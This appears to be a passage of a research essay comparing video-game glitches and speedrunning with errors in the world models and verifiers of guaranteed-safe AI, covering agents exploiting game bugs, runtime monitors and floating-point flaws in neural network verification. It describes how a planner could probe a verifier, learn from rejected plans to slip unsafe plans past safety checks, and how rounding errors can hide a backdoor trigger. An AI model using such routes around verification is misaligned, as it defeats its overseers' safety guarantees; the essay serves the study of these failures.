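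Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) provide a good test in *Back to Basics*. They trained neural networks to play Atari games using only the score and small greyscale images of the screen. Their method creates 798 random variations of a network, has each one play a game, and combines the 50 best into the next network.

In *Q\*bert*, a game about hopping between platforms, one of the three training runs produced a network that finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't advance to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million. The networks from the other two runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000. The researchers considered this a bug in the game but could not explain it.

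The network often failed to trigger the bug, scoring low in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in a short random wait at the start. Its average score was still about 263,000 because it scored so high in the other eight. A search for high scores can therefore select a glitch that usually fails.

Bergdahl and colleagues gave their agents a little more information, such as their own position and speed and the distance to objects in 12 directions. In one test level, the researchers left out the part of a wall that stops characters from walking through it. A scripted character that followed a prepared map of routes never went through the wall, but the learning agents soon did. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that not knowing how designers intend people to play helps the agents. However, the researchers planted this error, and it offered a shortcut to the goal. The result shows that a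 search will readily use an error within easy reach, but it is weaker evidence that a search can find errors testers have missed.

A later study at the same company, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), used a real game. The researchers trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Twenty ordinary training runs produced only two ways of scoring, one from each side of the goal. The researchers then trained a series of agents and gave no reward for shots too similar to an earlier agent's. In a single experiment, this method found six strategies that matched exploits already known to human testers. The exploits still worked because the researchers used an outdated version of the game.

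This is modest support for the discovery claim, because people had found all six exploits first. The agents also had inside information, since they received exact positions and part of their reward came from the game's own estimate of each shot's chance of scoring. The exploits took advantage of the goalie's behaviour rather than breaking the game's physics. The closest equivalent in a world model would be a wrong prediction about how a person will react.

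Together, these studies show that a program needs no outside knowledge to find an error that quickly raises its score. None of the studies produced anything like the code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*, where people worked through a long series of steps that brought no reward on their own. Outside knowledge seems to matter most for finding errors like that.

The sceptics' objection also applies less to guaranteed-safe AI than to AI in general. It is a reason to doubt that an AI system could find glitches in reality, but a planner could have the same access to its world model that a speedrunner has to a game.

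### What a planner could know about its world model

Dalrymple and colleagues set no conditions on how developers build the AI planner. The guarantee comes from the world model and the verifier, so the planner could be a narrow program or a general one that has read every document about the model. The researchers also want experts to be able to audit the model and outsiders to be able to discuss the specification. This openness helps people find mistakes, but the planner could get the same material unless developers withhold it.

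A speedrunner who understands a game's code knows what will work, but a planner that reads its world model learns only what the model predicts. To recognise an error in the model, the planner must also know something about the world that the model leaves out or gets wrong. A general system trained on the scientific literature might have that knowledge, but a narrow planner probably would not, and it would exploit errors only by accident, through the optimizer's curse.

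Developers could therefore limit what the planner knows about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar limit for the AI system that writes proofs, which would learn only mathematics and computer science. It would be much harder to build a planner for medicine or driving that knew so little and was still useful.

Stopping a planner from querying the model is also hard, because the model's purpose is to predict what would happen after a given action. Dalrymple and colleagues describe automated planners that use the model to construct plans that meet the specification from the start. Such a planner can test and discard many plans before anyone sees one.

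Developers could instead keep the model hidden and let the planner submit only finished plans to the verifier. Limiting the number of submissions would then offer real protection. Suppose one unsafe plan in 10,000 passes by mistake. A planner that submits unsafe plans at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting one through in 10 attempts, and about a 63 percent chance in 10,000.

The limit gives less protection if the planner learns from its rejected plans. It can keep the parts of a plan that seem to work and change the rest, much as a runner returns to a saved state and tries a different jump. The planner learns more from a verifier that reports each plan's estimated risk than from one that only accepts or rejects plans.

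### A faster time or a safe enough plan

For a speedrunner, a faster time is always better. The runner Suigi has held all five main *Super Mario 64* records since November 2024. GamesRadar+'s *$8,000 is on the line for the Super Mario 64 speedrunner* reports that he offered $1,000 to anyone who beat one of them, and that donations raised the prize to nearly $8,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, want safety specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". They therefore rule out any score that can rise without limit. An upper limit is necessary but not sufficient. A score of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of safety checks in a plan, can never exceed 1, but adding another check always raises it. A pass mark, such as a risk below one in a million, lets the planner stop once a plan meets it.

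How much this helps depends on how common safe plans are. Suppose the planner tries plans at random and takes the first one that passes. Suppose also that all safe plans pass, and that one plan in 100,000 is unsafe but passes because of an error in the model. If one plan in ten is safe, the planner will choose an unsafe plan about 0.01 percent of the time. If only one plan in a million is safe, the unsafe plans that pass outnumber the safe ones ten to one, and the planner will choose an unsafe plan about 91 percent of the time.

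Agents can find exploits even when they have a target they can reach, as the hockey agents did. Fuchs and colleagues stopped training an agent once it scored on 90 percent of its attempts, or earlier if it stopped improving. Ordinary play probably offers few ways to beat the goalie that often.

Most of the benefit can disappear if the planner also tries to do some task as well as possible. Its problem is then to choose the plan π that

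maximizes *U*(π), subject to *S*(π) ≥ *c*,

where *U* is the score for the task, *S* is the plan's safety according to the model, and *c* is the pass mark. A plan can satisfy the safety condition completely, but the planner still has a reason to keep searching for a higher *U*.

Suppose an AI planner compares ten million plans, half of them unsafe, and one unsafe plan in 100,000 passes the safety check by mistake. About 50 unsafe plans will pass, along with five million safe ones. If safety has no effect on the task score, the planner will almost certainly choose a safe plan. But if ignoring safety makes a plan much better at the task, one of those 50 will probably score highest. So a specification that a plan can fully satisfy removes the reason to search for ever safer plans, but the planner can still gain by finding unsafe plans that pass.

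In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI system manages a data centre and aims for the "optimal allocation" of computing resources within economic, legal and security constraints. Like "glitchless" speedrunning, this task combines rules with a score that can always improve.

Developers could set a pass mark for the task as well, so that the planner stops when it finds an allocation that is good enough. This would restore some of the benefit but reduce performance somewhat. It would work best on tasks where plans that are both good and safe are common, since safe plans are again rare among those that meet a difficult pass mark.

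### Correcting a model after each find

Errors in old games last partly because runners can choose which version to play. The Shindou edition removed the backwards long jump, but runners kept using it by playing other versions. A planner has to use the model its developers supply, so once they correct an error, no later plan can exploit it. A known error in a well-maintained model would therefore not last for decades, as glitches in old games have.

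Developers can only correct errors they know about. Speedrunners usually publish the glitches they find, because they want credit and leaderboards require evidence. A planner just returns a plan with a good score. If the plan relies on an error that nobody spots in advance, the error may become visible only when the plan fails, though runtime monitoring could catch some failures early.

It can also be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Fuchs and colleagues warn that developers can't assume they have fixed an exploit just because a new search fails to find it. Two searches of the same version of the hockey game found somewhat different strategies, so a new search may miss an exploit that still works. Testing the old agent against the new goalie isn't conclusive either, because a small change can confuse the agent without removing the weakness. Human testers therefore still have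 to try the exploit themselves.

The same study gives some idea of how quickly a search runs out of new finds. In the longer experiment, the researchers trained 30 agents over 48 hours. Each of the first ten found a new strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, but only three of the last 11 did. The count includes legitimate ways to score and depends on how different two strategies had to be to count as separate, so it doesn't show that few exploits were left. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected and their system initially failed to record.

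Correcting the model also means repeating the proofs, since each proof holds only for the model it used. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. Developers could use each renewal to correct errors found since the last one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take fewer resources once good specifications and methods exist, which would make frequent renewals more practical.

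If an error causes irreversible harm the first time a plan uses it, correcting it afterward is too late. Developers would have to find such errors before deployment, with their own glitch hunters and search programs. The glitches found late in *Super Mario 64* suggest that finding none would not be enough to show that the model is safe to use.

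## Games are closed, and the modelled world is open

A glitch only has to work in the game, so a glitch hunter can test it by trying it. A plan made with a world model has to work in the world, which may not behave as the model predicts. A game engine also has a fixed list of inputs and rules, whereas a world model can leave out things that affect the outcome. But people can compare a world model with the world and correct it, while they can check a game engine only against the designers' intentions.

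### Intention, model and reality

Some robot simulators have glitches similar to Mario's wall moonwalk. According to *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), programs tested in a simulator can come to rely on its quirks, for example by taking shortcuts through space that a robot could not cross. Unlike Mario's glitch, such a shortcut fails when the program runs on a real robot.

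| | Mario goes through a wall | A planner sends a robot through a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Walls stop Mario | The model shows which routes a robot can take |
| What the program computes | Mario comes out on the other side | The robot comes out on the other side |
| Reality | Mario comes out on the other side | The robot hits the wall |
| Who gains | The runner, who saves time | Nobody: the plan gets a good score, but the robot never arrives |
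| When people notice | As soon as it happens | When the robot hits the wall, unless someone checks the route first |

The runner's gain is real because the engine determines what happens in the game. In guaranteed-safe AI, the closest equivalent of a glitch is therefore often a fault in the safety specification. A plan that exploits such a fault does exactly what the model predicts and meets the written rules, but is not what people wanted. Glitches are good evidence that a search can find gaps between a rule and its purpose.

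Cases where we can compare a model with the thing it models give better evidence about gaps between models and reality. The *Doom* agent's trick for making fireballs disappear worked in the learned model but failed in the actual game. The *Super Mario 64* team found routes that worked in an emulator but crashed the console.

An error in a world model can also bring a real gain if the model is right about the benefit and wrong about the harm. Suppose a delivery robot's model correctly predicts that a shortcut saves five minutes but leaves out the people who walk there. The parcel arrives sooner, but someone may get hurt. A planner that knew about this omission and aimed only for speed would have a reason to use it, much as a speedrunner has a reason to use a glitch. It would have no such reason to choose a route that it knew led into a wall.

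### What a model leaves out

Everything that affects the next state of a game is in its current state or the player's input, unless the console itself malfunctions. A world model has no such guarantee. Let *u* stand for something that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. The world then computes

*s*′ = *g*(*s*, *a*, *u*),

while the model computes *m*(*s*, *a*). If *u* stayed the same in all the training and test data, the model can match every recording and still be wrong when *u* changes. Testing every state and action in the model would not reveal the problem unless *u* also varied during the tests. A uniform error bound therefore has to hold for every value of *u*, even if nobody has thought of *u*.

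*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that delivers packages. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe. The model has no data on the forklifts that sometimes drive through the shortcut.

A few trips through the shortcut without a collision would not show that it is safe. If each trip had a 5 percent chance of a collision, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of making ten trips without one.

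Data can also leave out a whole type of event. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes attempts to rebuild a learned simulator of a walking robot from 10,000 rows of recordings, none of which showed a fall. The rebuilt simulators predicted other recordings accurately, and the researchers then used them to train walking policies. Simulators built from a single network predicted that these policies would fall in at most one of 512 episodes, but the policies fell in all 80 episodes when the researchers tested them under physics. This is a clear case of both model exploitation and omission, because recordings of a robot walking well contain almost no information about how it falls.

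A world model can also omit how people adapt. A computer-controlled goalie responds to a trick the same way until someone changes the program, but pedestrians who learn that a robot always stops for them may start stepping in front of it. The outcome of an action then depends partly on how the robot has behaved before, and a model trained on people who had never met the robot would not account for this.

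Side effects are easy to omit because a model can be useful for its task without them. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict only what matters for a task may discard facts that matter for safety. Two situations can lead to the same reward and still differ in which actions are safe. A cleaning robot's model could predict perfectly how much dirt each product removes and contain nothing about the fumes.

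These examples suggest that glitches may understate the problem. Forward and colleagues' catalogue of 237 glitches could not include any omissions of this kind, because a game engine has no outside world to leave out. Omissions are also harder to find by inspection, because a reader has to notice that something is missing from the world model, whereas the faulty rule behind any glitch is in the game's code for a patient reader to find.

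Every model leaves out almost everything, though, and most omissions are harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model cover the effects that matter to the specification. For a narrow task, experts may be able to list these effects with some confidence. Listing them is much harder when the plan affects many people or the specification forbids harm in general.

### From the simulator to the robot

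Robotics has decades of evidence on what happens when plans made in a model are carried out in the real world. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used an evolutionary search to produce neural networks that controlled a simulated wheeled robot less than six centimetres wide, then loaded the networks onto the real robot. They based the simulator on careful measurements of the robot's motors and sensors and deliberately left out details they judged unimportant, such as the height of objects.

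One network had to steer a robot around an arena without hitting anything. In a simulator with no random noise, it learned to turn exactly 90 degrees each time and could circle the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path. The network ignored the sensors on one side, and the robot hit objects.

Too much noise caused a different failure. Another network steered towards a lamp using two light sensors, one on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensor readings were too low to drive it forwards. In a simulator with twice the real amount of noise, the noise occasionally raised both readings at once, which drove the robot forwards. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to make their learned model harder to exploit, but this network came to depend on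 the extra noise.

With a realistic amount of noise, most networks behaved much the same on the robot as in the simulator. The average scores for how well the behaviour matched, out of ten, were 8.0 and 7.8 on the two tasks with realistic noise, 6.2 and 5.6 with none, and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise. The researchers scored only five networks per condition, and did so by eye, so the exact differences mean little. The individual failures are more informative, because each search had tried only about a thousand networks.

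*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured the gap with modern systems. Hickok built a detailed simulation of a cheap robot arm and ran five controllers on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, first in the simulator and then on the real arm. Four were neural networks trained on demonstrations people recorded in the simulator. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

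| Controller | Success in the simulator | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The controllers succeeded 126 times in the simulator, and 57 of those attempts failed on the real arm. Only ten attempts failed in the simulator but succeeded on the real arm. An ordinary mistake caused a large part of the gap. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones.

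The simulator still ranked the five controllers correctly. This is encouraging, since model exploitation requires the model to score a worse plan above a better one. But the bottom two controllers differed by only one success on the real arm, so the ranking could easily have come out differently. The controllers had also learned by copying people, whereas a planner that searched the simulator for high scores would be more likely to find the simulator's errors.

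In *HANDFUL*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested plans that did come from such a search. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a simulated robot hand to hold a block while doing something else, such as pressing a button. For each of five tasks, they saved 50 attempts that succeeded in the simulator. In each trial on a real hand, they replayed the movements from the attempt whose starting block position best matched the real block's. The movements worked in 10 of 15 trials on the easiest task and in 4 of 15 on the hardest.

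Although every plan had worked in the simulator, 41 of 75 trials failed. In 27 of those, the hand completed the second task but dropped the block. Simulator errors can't account for all of these failures, because the real block was never in exactly the saved position and the hand replayed its movements without adjusting to what happened. A program that Foong and colleagues trained on human demonstrations succeeded slightly less often overall, at 39 percent, which suggests that the tasks themselves are hard. Neither this study nor Hickok's compared searched plans with ordinary ones, so they can't show how much of the gap came from selection.

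Failures like these also help people correct the model. A builder can then weigh the bin and change one number. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier project in which controllers developed in a simulator worked poorly on the same kind of robot, but succeeded after the search continued for a few generations in the real world. A game engine can't be corrected this way, because nothing that happens in the game contradicts it.

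However, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes how a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator can get worse before real data corrects what it learned there. The robot chooses actions using estimates of their value from the simulator. If it overrates an action, it may take that action more often and reach situations where its estimates are even less reliable.

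### Checking the model while the system runs

Builders can also compare the model with reality during use and switch to a safer action when the two disagree. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such checks from a proof about the model, using the example of a water tank that must not overflow.

In the model, a controller sets the flow *f* in litres per second, with a negative value meaning that water drains out. The tank holds at most *m* litres and currently contains *x*. The controller runs again within ε seconds, so the tank is safe until then if

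−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε.

For example, if a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and the controller runs every 10 seconds, the flow must be at most 0.5 litres per second. The proof covers every controller that obeys this rule. In practice, a more complicated program may choose the flow, and valves may leak, so the system repeats these steps in each cycle:

1. Sensors measure the water level. A *model monitor* compares it with the predicted level, which is the previous level plus the flow multiplied by the time elapsed. It allows some slack for small effects that the model ignores.
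2. The controller proposes a new flow, and a *controller monitor* checks that it obeys the rule above.
3. A *prediction monitor* works out how high the water could rise before the next cycle if the real flow differed from the chosen one by up to some fixed amount.
4. If any check fails, the system replaces the controller's choice with a fallback action, such as closing the inlet.

An alarm that sounds when the tank overflows would be simpler, but it would come too late. The model monitor can also react too late. Suppose the controller sets the flow to 0.5 litres per second and a faulty valve lets in another 0.1. After 10 seconds, the tank would have to hold 101 litres, one more than its capacity, and the model monitor detects the mismatch only then.

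A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.1 litres per second would have prevented this by rejecting any flow above 0.4. But if the valve lets in an extra 0.3, a flow of 0.4 passes the check and the total still reaches 102 litres. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. Without a known limit, the monitor can still detect a mismatch when it takes a measurement, but the fallback can at best reduce the damage.

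The fallback may also depend on the part of the model that has failed. Opening the drain is a good response to a leaking inlet but does nothing if the drain is blocked. Some systems have no safe fallback, or no time to use it. In Wang and colleagues' example of a robot whose model has lost track of an obstacle, a delay in carrying out commands may leave the robot too little time to stop.

A monitor can catch a cause or effect missing from the model only if it changes something the system measures. In the water tank, the leak isn't in the model, but it changes the water level, which the system measures. If the water were contaminated, the level would still match every prediction and no alarm would sound. Builders can add sensors for side effects they have thought of, even if the model omits them.

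Too little slack causes constant false alarms, and too much lets real problems through. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to programs running on robot hardware. Its proofs guarantee safety only if the model of the physical environment is accurate, and monitors check this during use. Delgrange proposes that the system also track how reliable each part of its model is. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data on it. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange reports no experiment testing it.

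Run-time monitoring is also part of a large programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan from May 2026, describes monitoring as an extra layer of defence that checks whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. Some of the systems the programme hopes to certify would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one guarantee covering all three.

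A monitor of this kind couldn't detect glitches in a game, because the game would always match its engine's predictions, even as Mario passed through a wall. To detect the glitch, the monitor would need a description of what the designers intended. World models may contain kinds of error that games can't, but such a monitor lets their builders detect some of those errors.

### Software and other intermediate cases

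ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. By May 2026, AI had advanced faster than the agency expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers seemed less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first area of application.

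Ammann favours starting there mainly because AI systems are getting better at attacking software, which makes the need urgent, and because they could also do much of the laborious work of writing proofs. She points to an earlier American programme in which software with formal proofs, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

Software also resembles a game more closely than a warehouse or a hospital does. A program has exact rules, and a proof can refer to the same code that the computer runs, so the model is less likely to differ from what it describes. Many security flaws are like glitches, in that the program follows its code but the result is not what its designers wanted. An attacker who finds such a flaw gains real access, just as a speedrunner who finds a glitch saves real time. The evidence from games should therefore transfer better to cybersecurity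 than to most other uses of world models, at least for programs without proofs.

But software is only partly closed. It runs on hardware that can fail, exchanges data with other programs, and has users who may give away their passwords. In 2026, AI developers discovered that some test environments they had thought were closed were connected to outside systems. A proof about a program covers such connections only if the model includes them.

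As its tools improve, ARIA plans to move from ordinary programs to software that runs across many computers, then to code verified together with a model of the hardware, and eventually to systems that control physical processes. Possible applications include power grids, transport and medical devices. At each stage, the model has to cover more of the world, and there is more it could leave out.

In some of these settings, people can simplify the world instead of making the model more complete. The warehouse's owners could ban forklifts from the shortcut or put a locked gate across it. The model would then need to include the gate and the chance that someone leaves it open, but not the habits of every forklift driver. This works for a single building, though it may reduce the speed that made the shortcut attractive.

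Nobody can close off an economy or an epidemic from outside influences. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models of such systems may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, because the causes involved are uncertain. A proof of consistency can show that a model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself, but not that people will stay at home when the model predicts they will.

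## Time steps and rounded numbers

Physical objects move continuously, but a game engine moves its objects in steps and rounds their positions to a limited number of digits. Several famous glitches depend on this. Builders can write a world model as equations without steps or rounding, but the computers that solve those equations and run the controllers use both.

### Skipping through walls

Suppose a game engine runs 60 steps a second, and a player throws a ball 0.2 m wide at a wall 0.2 m thick. After each step, the engine checks whether the ball and the wall overlap, which they do if their centres are less than 0.2 m apart. The ball therefore overlaps the wall for 0.4 m of its path. A ball that moves less than 0.4 m per step will overlap the wall during at least one check, but a faster ball can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next. The threshold speed is 0.4 ×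 60 = 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h.

Above that speed, the result depends on where the ball starts. At 30 metres per second it moves 0.5 m per step, so a ball thrown from a random distance skips the wall one time in five. A player who can move up to 20 cm before throwing can make it skip the wall every time.

Programmers call this tunnelling, and some engines allow it by default. According to GDQuest's *Continuous Collision Detection (CCD)* (2025), the Godot engine moves each object to its new position and checks for collisions only there. The usual fix is continuous collision detection, which checks the whole path. If the ball's centre starts a step 0.3 m from the wall's centre and would travel 0.5 m, the engine calculates that they will touch a fifth of the way through the step.

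In *Continuous Collision*, a talk about game physics, Catto describes two ways the engine can then handle the rest of the step. It can leave the ball at the point of impact, which may cause a visible hitch, or simulate the remaining time as a shorter step, which takes more processing. To save processing in *Diablo 3*, Catto used the continuous method only for collisions between moving objects and fixed ones.

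Continuous collision detection also has limits in other engines. According to Unity's *Continuous collision detection (CCD)*, developers should select the objects that need it. Panda3D's *Bullet Continuous Collision Detection* describes a physics library that checks the path of a sphere instead of the object's real shape, which would be too slow. According to DigitalRune's documentation, its method can still miss some collisions caused by rotation. One of avian2d's two methods can miss collisions with objects that spin very fast, and it sometimes reports collisions that never happen.

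A world model that checks for collisions only at the end of each step would have the same fault, with consequences that could be worse than in a game. If a robot arm swings quickly enough, it might pass through a person between checks and the model would register no contact, while a slower swing would register a hit. A planner told to finish quickly without hitting anyone would then favour the faster swing on both counts.

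### The extra floors in *Super Mario 64*

The "parallel universes" that players found in *Super Mario 64* come from how the game stores numbers. It keeps Mario's position as a floating-point number, which has a fixed number of digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. To find the floor beneath him, the game converts this position to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives these limits, and the documentation of the decompiled code, Super Mario 64 Source, also links the parallel universes to this conversion.

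When a position is out of range, the conversion drops its highest binary digits, which is the same as adding or subtracting 65,536 until the result fits. If the level has a floor at 1,000, the game also finds it at 66,536, because 66,536 − 65,536 = 1,000. At 40,000, the game checks for a floor at −25,536 and finds none, because the code sets the level boundary at 8,192 units from the centre, as Super Mario 64 Source shows. The floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units in both horizontal directions, with wide gaps between the copies.

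Only the floors repeat in this way. According to the pannenkoek2012 Wikia, a fan wiki named after a player known for studying the game, the check for walls uses Mario's unconverted position, so Mario can walk around in a copy of the level that has no walls.

Mario has to move extremely fast to reach a copy of the floor. The game splits his movement in each frame into four parts and blocks him if any part ends where there is no floor. All four parts must therefore end on a copy, so he must travel 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 units in one frame, which is 16 times the full width allowed for a level. The four checks quadruple the speed he needs but do not prevent the trick.

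The game limits Mario's forward speed, but the backwards long jump lets him keep accelerating backwards, so he can go farther and faster than the programmers expected.

### How errors combine

Neither error in this glitch is small, although people often cite glitches like it as evidence that small errors can combine into a large effect. The conversion can be wrong by 65,536 units or more, and the gap in the speed limit is enough by itself to let Mario past locked doors. The two errors combine because the conversion is correct only while Mario stays near the level, and the movement rules don't guarantee that he will. A tester could check the conversion at every position inside every level and find no fault.

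Similar errors have caused real accidents. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, cite a faulty conversion between number types that destroyed a rocket worth $370 million. The rocket was Ariane 5, whose guidance software tried in June 1996 to convert a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer that was too small to hold it. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the number within range.

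*Super Mario 64* also has a glitch in which tiny errors do add up. GamesRadar's *Behold a Super Mario 64 player discovered that a 34 frame loop* reports on a rolling log that players can push out of place. The game stores the log's speed more precisely than its position, so it rounds the position whenever the log moves. Suppose the position can change only in units of 0.01. A movement of 0.006 forwards rounds up to 0.01, while movements of 0.004 and 0.002 backwards both round to zero. The log should be back where it started, but the game has moved it forwards by 0.01. In the game itself, a player has to repeat a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times, over 36 days, to push the log through a cliff, and nobody has found a use for doing so.

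A verifier can fairly easily bound the rounding error in the log. Rounding to the nearest stored value moves a number by at most half the gap between neighbouring values, so the total error can't exceed that amount multiplied by the number of roundings. This limit becomes loose for long plans, but it holds for all inputs.

Attempting a proof could also expose the fault behind the parallel universes. To prove that the floor check is correct, a verifier would have to show from the movement rules that Mario's position always stays between −32,768 and 32,767. The attempt would fail because nothing limits his backward speed. The programmers would learn about the missing limit even if nobody had ever thought of jumping backwards up a staircase.

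Combined errors are harder to rule out when one part of a model relies on an assumption about the world that nobody has proved. Suppose engineers model a delivery robot's braking from measurements at speeds up to 3 metres per second. A separate model of its motor gives a top speed of 2 metres per second but leaves out hills. On a steep slope the robot reaches 4 metres per second, and the braking model no longer applies. Both models passed their own tests, and a proof about the combined model would succeed, because in that model the robot never goes faster than 2 metres per second.

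The combination claim therefore holds for verified models, but in a narrower form than usually stated. Separately tested parts can fail together when one takes another outside the range it was built for. Proofs can catch this inside the model, so the danger is mainly in assumptions about the world. The *Super Mario 64* example doesn't show how often such pairs occur. Players had used the backwards long jump to skip doors for years before they combined it with the conversion, which may be partly why they found this pair.

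### Models that change continuously

A hybrid automaton is a model that combines continuous change with sudden switches. It has one or more modes, each with differential equations that describe how quantities change. Other rules determine when the system can switch and what happens when it does. Mitsch and Platzer's water tank is an example, since the water level changes continuously while the controller sets a new flow every few seconds.

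We can model the ball and the wall with only one mode and one switch. Let *x* be the position of the ball's centre and *v* its velocity. The wall's centre is at 0, and the ball approaches from the left.

- Flight: *x* changes at the rate *v* and stays at or below −0.2.
- Bounce: when *x* = −0.2 and *v* is positive, *v* becomes −*v*.

To reach the other side, the ball would have to pass through every position in between, including −0.2, where it bounces. Its speed makes no difference, so the limit of 24 metres per second no longer applies. Without simulating any throws, a verifier can prove that *x* never exceeds −0.2, because the condition is true at the start and neither flight nor a bounce can make it false.

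Continuous models also have oddities. If a ball keeps half its speed each time it bounces on the floor, each bounce takes half as long as the last. If the first bounce takes one second, the ball completes infinitely many bounces within two seconds, and the automaton never gets past the two-second mark. A proof about everything the automaton can do would then cover only those two seconds.

A computer still has to approximate the solution in small time steps, because most differential equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down. If the program checks for collisions only at the end of each step, the ball can skip the wall again. A more careful program calculates a range that contains every position the ball passes through during the step. If the ball travels 0.5 m, the range covers all of it, so the program can't miss the wall.

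Sensors also reintroduce time steps, because they take readings at intervals. A ball 0.2 metres wide that crosses a thin light beam at 10 metres per second blocks it for 0.02 seconds. A sensor that checks the beam ten times a second will miss the ball four times out of five. A model can allow for the delays between readings if its builders include them, as the rule for the water tank did.

Rounding in the controller can also make the tank overflow. Suppose the tank has room for 5 more litres and the controller runs every 3 seconds. The rule allows a flow of up to 5/3 (1.666…) litres per second. A chip that rounds to two decimal places would set the flow to 1.67 and let in 5.01 litres, so the tank would overflow even though the proof is correct. Rounding down would solve this, but the engineers first have to notice that the chip rounds numbers the proof treats as exact.

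### Rounding in verified neural networks

Neural networks provide direct evidence of how rounding can affect a proof. Verifiers often check a network for robustness, which means that changing an image by less than a set amount never changes how the network classifies it. Many verifiers prove this for exact arithmetic, but computers run the networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

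Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which the verifier and the running network disagreed. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and adjusted it with tiny random changes. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an altered image that changed the answer even though the verifier had ruled this out. A fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

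In Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues' *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), the harmful rounding happened inside the verifier. A standard 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷. If a computer then subtracts 10¹⁷, the result is 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, the result is 1. The researchers built a network that did the calculation in the safe order. With each of the three equation solvers it could use, the verifier lost the 1 and accepted the network in every configuration of the basic design. The researchers used this error to hide a switch that a bright pixel in the top left corner would turn on in a network.

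Since then, researchers have built verifiers that account for more of the rounding. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that calculates with exact fractions. Because of rounding, an earlier, unverified program had calculated that a small network's sensitivity to its input was zero. Exact fractions prevent such errors in the verifier, but the network itself still rounds its own calculations.

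In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this remaining gap matters. He found images that the exact program wrongly certified, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. The usual test for handwritten digits allows changes of 0.3 on the same scale. When he searched at the usual sizes, he found no false certificates for networks trained in the ordinary way.

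Murray then made the digit network's rounding errors much larger by adding a million to the value of every neuron in one layer and cancelling the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The exact program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but he found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. The same change to a network for small colour photographs produced at least 370 false certificates. Rounding therefore did almost no harm in ordinary networks, but someone who could choose the weights could use it to produce false certificates.

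Murray's solution adds a term to the test for robustness. Let *M* be the lead of the network's top answer over a rival, *L* a limit on how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes, and ε the largest change allowed. The exact program certifies an image if *M* > *L*ε for every rival. Murray's program requires

*M* > *L*ε + *D*,

where *D* limits the effect of rounding on the lead. *D* covers every image within the allowed distance, so it is a uniform error bound for that region.

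The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the program certifies, for networks that use 32-bit numbers. For the last column, Murray tightened *D* by running the network at higher precision and measuring the rounding errors.

| Images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
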